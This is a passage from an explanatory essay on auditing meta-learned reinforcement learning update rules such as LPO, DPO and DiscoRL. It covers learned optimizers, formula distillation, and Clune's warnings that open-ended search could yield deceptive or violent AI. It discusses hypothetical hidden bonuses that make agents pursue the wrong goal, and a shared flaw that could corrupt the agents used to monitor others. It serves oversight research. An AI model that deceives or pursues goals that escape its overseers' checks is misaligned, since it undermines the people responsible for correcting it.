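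Since f depends on only two quantities, Lu and colleagues could plot how strongly the rule pushes an action's probability up or down for every combination of them. They picked out two features and wrote a formula, called DPO, that has both (it is unrelated to the preference-optimization loss of the same name):

f = ReLU(x − 2 tanh(x/2)), with x = (ρ − 1)A, if A ≥ 0,
f = ReLU(x − 0.6 tanh(x/0.6)), with x = A log ρ, if A < 0.

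ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Differentiating ρA − f with respect to ρ gives the push on the action. The table compares it with PPO's push when PPO's clipping limit is 0.2:

| Advantage | New probability relative to old | PPO's push | DPO's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| +1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

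For good actions, DPO's push to make them more probable fades gradually, while PPO's stops abruptly. In the last row, the rule makes an action more probable even though it turned out worse than expected. At this advantage, the push changes sign once the probability has fallen to about 56 percent of its old value, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor. On the robot used in the search, policies trained with LPO or DPO stayed more random than those trained with PPO throughout training, although nobody had added a bonus for randomness.

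An overseer would want to know about this sort of preference, and anyone with the formula can work it out on paper. The formula also seems to have lost little, since DPO performed as well as LPO. Lu and colleagues left out some sharp spikes in the learned function near ρ = 1 because adding them to the formula didn't improve performance. That is sensible when designing an algorithm, but an audit would also need to examine the spikes, because they might affect behaviour in other tasks even if they don't affect scores in these.

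### Familiar methods inside learned optimizers

*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) analyzes recurrent networks that had learned to train other models. Each of these learned optimizers received only a parameter's gradient and returned a change to that parameter. The researchers trained one for each of four small tasks, the largest being a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. They also tried 2,500 settings each for momentum, RMSProp and Adam, but the learned optimizers still beat all three on the score used in the search.

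They used two tools. The first was to hold the network's memory fixed and plot its output against the gradient. A steep line means a high learning rate, and a line that flattens at the ends means that the optimizer limits its response to very large gradients, a known technique called gradient clipping. The second was to find memory states that stay put when the gradient is zero, and to approximate the network near them with linear equations. Each direction v_j in the memory then follows

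v_j ← β_j v_j + α_j g + constant,

where g is the gradient. This is the textbook formula for momentum, a running average of past gradients. If β_j is 0.9, for example, the influence of a gradient halves in about seven steps.

With these tools, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found momentum and clipping in the learned optimizers, and in two of them a learning-rate schedule that ran without any input. They also found that large gradients pushed the memory into regions where the network took smaller steps, which has a similar effect to RMSProp but works in a new way. The digit optimizer used different learning rates for different layers, though the researchers couldn't tell whether it was responding to the layers or to something correlated with them.

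They concluded that they still lacked an overall picture of how the mechanisms fit together, even though the networks they studied had a single input. With 18 possible actions, DiscoRL's meta-network receives 11,400 numbers per step from y and z alone, or about 330,000 over 29 steps of experience. The same weights process every action, which makes the problem smaller than these figures suggest, but the function still has too many inputs to plot.

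### Distilling rules into formulas

Researchers can have a program search for a formula that imitates a network, instead of inspecting the network themselves. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, ran learned optimizers on small tasks and recorded the last 20 gradients along with each optimizer's response. An evolutionary search then combined operations such as addition, square roots and tanh into formulas that reproduced those responses. One formula contained a weighted sum of past gradients, a step size that shrank over time and functions that limited large updates, all of which are familiar from hand-designed optimizers.

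The formulas usually trained a small image classifier almost as well as the original networks:

| Learned optimizer | Complexity score | Loss with the network | Loss with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients, improved meta-training | 220.6 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Rescaled gradients | 104.7 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Rescaled gradients, improved meta-training | 121.4 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Rescaled gradients, smaller network | 80.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
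| Smaller network, extra inputs | 67.0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The most complex optimizer lost the most. For the others, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

The formula for the last optimizer accounted for 88 percent of the variance in the network's responses. As a check, Zheng and colleagues applied the same method to Adam, whose short formula they already knew, and the fitted formula accounted for only 89 percent. The missing 12 percent may therefore come from the fitting method, or it may reflect something the learned optimizer does that the formula doesn't capture.

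Even a much better fit could miss what an overseer most needs to find. The hypothetical rule described earlier adds 0.5 to an action's score whenever a certain event occurs. If the event occurs in 1 percent of steps, independently of the reward, and the reward has a variance of 1, the bonus has a variance of about 0.0025. A formula that left out the bonus would still account for 99.75 percent of the variance. For oversight, the cases in which the formula and the network disagree most are more useful than the average fit.

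Zheng and colleagues then adjusted the formula's coefficients on a network with 23.5 million parameters. With the adjusted formula, the network reached 95.40 percent accuracy on an image benchmark, compared with 95.31 percent for the best setting of plain gradient descent they tested. The adjustment made the formula more useful as an optimizer, but it is a less useful explanation because it no longer describes the network it came from.

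Distillation into formulas has done badly on more complicated rules. In the comparison of search methods by Goldie and colleagues, the formulas for OPEN, an optimizer with many inputs, were almost constant, and two distilled optimizers produced invalid numbers on new tasks. The researchers didn't attempt rules with a memory, since they calculated that a 20-step window of LPG's inputs would require 380 variables, far too many for the search. DiscoRL has hundreds of times as many variables.

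They also rated the results for interpretability. Neural networks rated lowest. Distilled formulas got a medium rating because they are full of unexplained constants. Algorithms written by a language model rated highest, partly because they come with plain-English explanations. The ratings were subjective, and a readable rule can still be puzzling, as DiscoPOP's one-line loss is.

### Clune's safety arguments

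Clune anticipated much of this in 2019, when he described dangers specific to AI-generating algorithms. He expected people to have less control over the values of an AI produced by an algorithm than over those of one they had built piece by piece. He also warned that a simulated world of ruthless competition might produce general AI sooner, but that the AI might be violent and deceptive because those traits helped agents survive there. Researchers could create such incentives by accident, or on purpose if they thought it would be faster.

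A second danger was that someone might succeed suddenly, by combining the right ingredients with enough computing power, and find out only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he considered it much more plausible on this path than on the manual one. DiscoRL provides little evidence either way, because its search could not invent new challenges.

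His third worry was that people would understand the result less well than a machine they had built module by module. He conceded that ordinary neural networks are already very hard to understand, and that larger ones may be so opaque that it makes no difference if an AI-GA's networks are even harder to understand. He added that what matters most for safety is how well people understand powerful AI around the time it arrives, not many years later.

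The concession is reasonable for agents, because nobody can read the goals of a large network trained with PPO either, but it is less convincing for learning rules. People who can't read an agent can still reason about how it was trained, and Turner's argument about reward depends on such reasoning. With an opaque rule, they lose this fallback in the cases where they need it most.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People use open-ended search because it finds things they wouldn't have thought of, so they can't list in advance everything it should avoid. Discovered update rules have a mild form of this problem. The researchers who found LPO had not asked for a rule that revives unpromising actions, and they learned of this behavior by plotting the rule.

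In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives three reasons for building self-improving AI at his company, Recursive. He thinks the benefits, such as cures for diseases, will probably outweigh the harms. He believes humanity will build self-improving AI in any case, so people who care about safety should help build it. He also thinks open-ended algorithms can make AI development safer.

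Clune had already given the second reason in his 2019 essay, to justify publishing it. It is a stronger reason for publishing a warning than for founding a company. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, a well-funded company could make it arrive sooner, leaving less time to develop the understanding Clune himself called critical. He could reply that having careful developers involved would help more than the lost time would hurt, but that depends on how much safety work they do and whether others adopt it.

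The third reason is easier to test. Clune cites Rainbow Teaming, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play, methods that he and colleagues developed to find surprising abilities and failures in AI models automatically. These methods examine finished models, but similar ones should be possible for learning rules. GROOVE searches for levels on which A2C beats the learned rule, and uses them to improve the rule. An auditor could run the same kind of search but leave the levels out of training and test the rule on them. This search would find only faults that reduce reward, so the auditor would also need levels in which different goals lead to different actions.

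### What changes for an overseer

With a simple actor-critic rule, a person who knows the reward and the agent's value predictions can work out which actions an update will reinforce. They would have to run the meta-network to work this out for DiscoRL, but they can run it as often as they like and record every output, because the rule is an ordinary program.

The action values of DiscoRL's agents come from a hand-written formula, so an overseer could check, with little extra computation, how often the meta-network's policy target favours an action with a clearly lower value, as it would with the event bonus. Nobody appears to have tried this. Such a disagreement would be a warning sign but not always a fault, because a good rule may encourage exploration, as DPO does, and the values could be wrong in an unfamiliar environment. Disagreements that persisted late in training would deserve the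 most attention.

A shared rule also changes how faults are distributed. Suppose a developer trains 100 agents, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, about one agent will be faulty, and the other 99 can help catch it. If the fault lies in a rule they all share, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 are faulty, including any the developer uses to monitor the rest.

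Hand-designed rules are also shared, and far more widely. DQN's overestimation of values affected everyone who used it until researchers diagnosed the problem, which they could do because they could read the rule. Flaws can also appear when people use a rule in a new setting. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* attributes some of Disco103's trouble with teammates to updates that don't account for how the agent's learning will change its partner's. Most hand-designed rules don't account for this either, but their users can see the omission in the formula.

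In other respects, a rule is easier to oversee than an agent. Disco103's 754,000 parameters take up about 3 megabytes at ordinary precision, so a developer can freeze the rule, publish it and let anyone check that the copy in use is the one that passed the tests. Testing also takes little compute. For the main experiments on reward scale, Luo trained 1,008 agents on 117 million interactions in total, fewer than the 200 million steps DeepMind used for a single Atari agent.

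Overseers can measure rare faults by testing many agents. If 300 independently trained agents show no sign of a fault, an overseer can be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than 1 percent of agents trained in the same way. This bound doesn't extend to agents trained differently, which seriously limits its use. For example, small agents that play Catch can't deceive anyone or make long-term plans, so testing them can't show whether a rule would encourage a more capable agent to do so. Developers who used a discovered rule on a large model would have to repeat the tests at several sizes and watch for trends, much as they do for performance.

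### Safeguards

One option is to search only among rules that people can read. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search over update rules written as executable code, with the agent's architecture, optimizer and training loop held fixed. A reader can see what such a rule computes, but the code may also create auxiliary networks with their own parameters and memory. Reading the code would show that these networks exist, but not what they will learn. A search meant to help overseers would have to forbid these networks or limit their size.

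Lu and colleagues designed their network so that, in every rule the search could find, the penalty f is never negative, and both f and its slope are zero when the policy hasn't changed. These conditions guarantee that each update improves the agent's return or leaves it unchanged, and that the policy converges to the best possible one. The proof assumes that each update finds the exact maximum, whereas real agents take a few approximate steps. It also covers only the reward in the training environment, so it can't rule out an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

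Readable rules may perform worse than opaque ones. LPO and DPO beat PPO, but the discovered RL rule with the strongest benchmark results is an opaque network. The difference in performance may sometimes be small, though, since the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues found the very simple DQNReg alongside equally good formulas that were harder to interpret. When several rules score equally well, developers can pick the one they understand.

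Developers could also add a safety term to the meta-objective, so that the outer loop maximizes

J = E(G) − λE(C),

where G is the return, C measures some unwanted behaviour and λ sets its weight. No published search for an RL update rule appears to have included a term for the goals that agents acquire. To see what it might do, suppose that the event bonus raises returns by 0.1 in ordinary environments, because agents learn faster, and lowers them by 0.4 in environments where the event and the reward come apart. Without a safety term, the search will drop the bonus only if more than 20 percent of the environments are of the second kind. If C is the reward that agents give up to follow the event and λ is 3, about 6 percent is enough.

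A term like this covers only the faults that somebody thought of. DiscoRL's outer loop also spans just 20 updates at a time, so it would give little weight to unwanted behaviour that took much longer to develop. Once a test is part of the meta-objective, a good result on it is no longer independent evidence. Luo proposes that future searches directly reward qualities such as robustness to reward scale and adaptation to change, but developers who do this will need other tests to check whether it worked.

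Those tests should use new agents and tasks that the search never used. They should also include agents trained with the rule's random starting weights, as *GREMLIN* does, to separate the effect of the search from that of the hand-designed parts around it. Luo adds that testers should establish that agents can do a task before drawing conclusions about the rule from their behaviour. For instance, testers can learn nothing about how Disco103 uses its memory from the failed runs on Atari Pong. Testers should also train enough agents. If 40 percent of agents fail, as two of *GREMLIN*'s five did on Space Invaders, a test with two agents will miss the problem 36 percent of the time.

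Records of the search would help overseers decide what to test. *GREMLIN* documents how its games were generated and filtered, how long agents trained, and which exact version of Disco103 it used for comparison. It reports that every game in the search lasted exactly 128 steps, that the agents could see a clock, and that nothing they did could end a game early. An auditor who read this would know to start by testing the rule on tasks that agents can end themselves, such as Acrobot, which ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal. It would be very hard to tell from the rule's weights that the search had included no such tasks.
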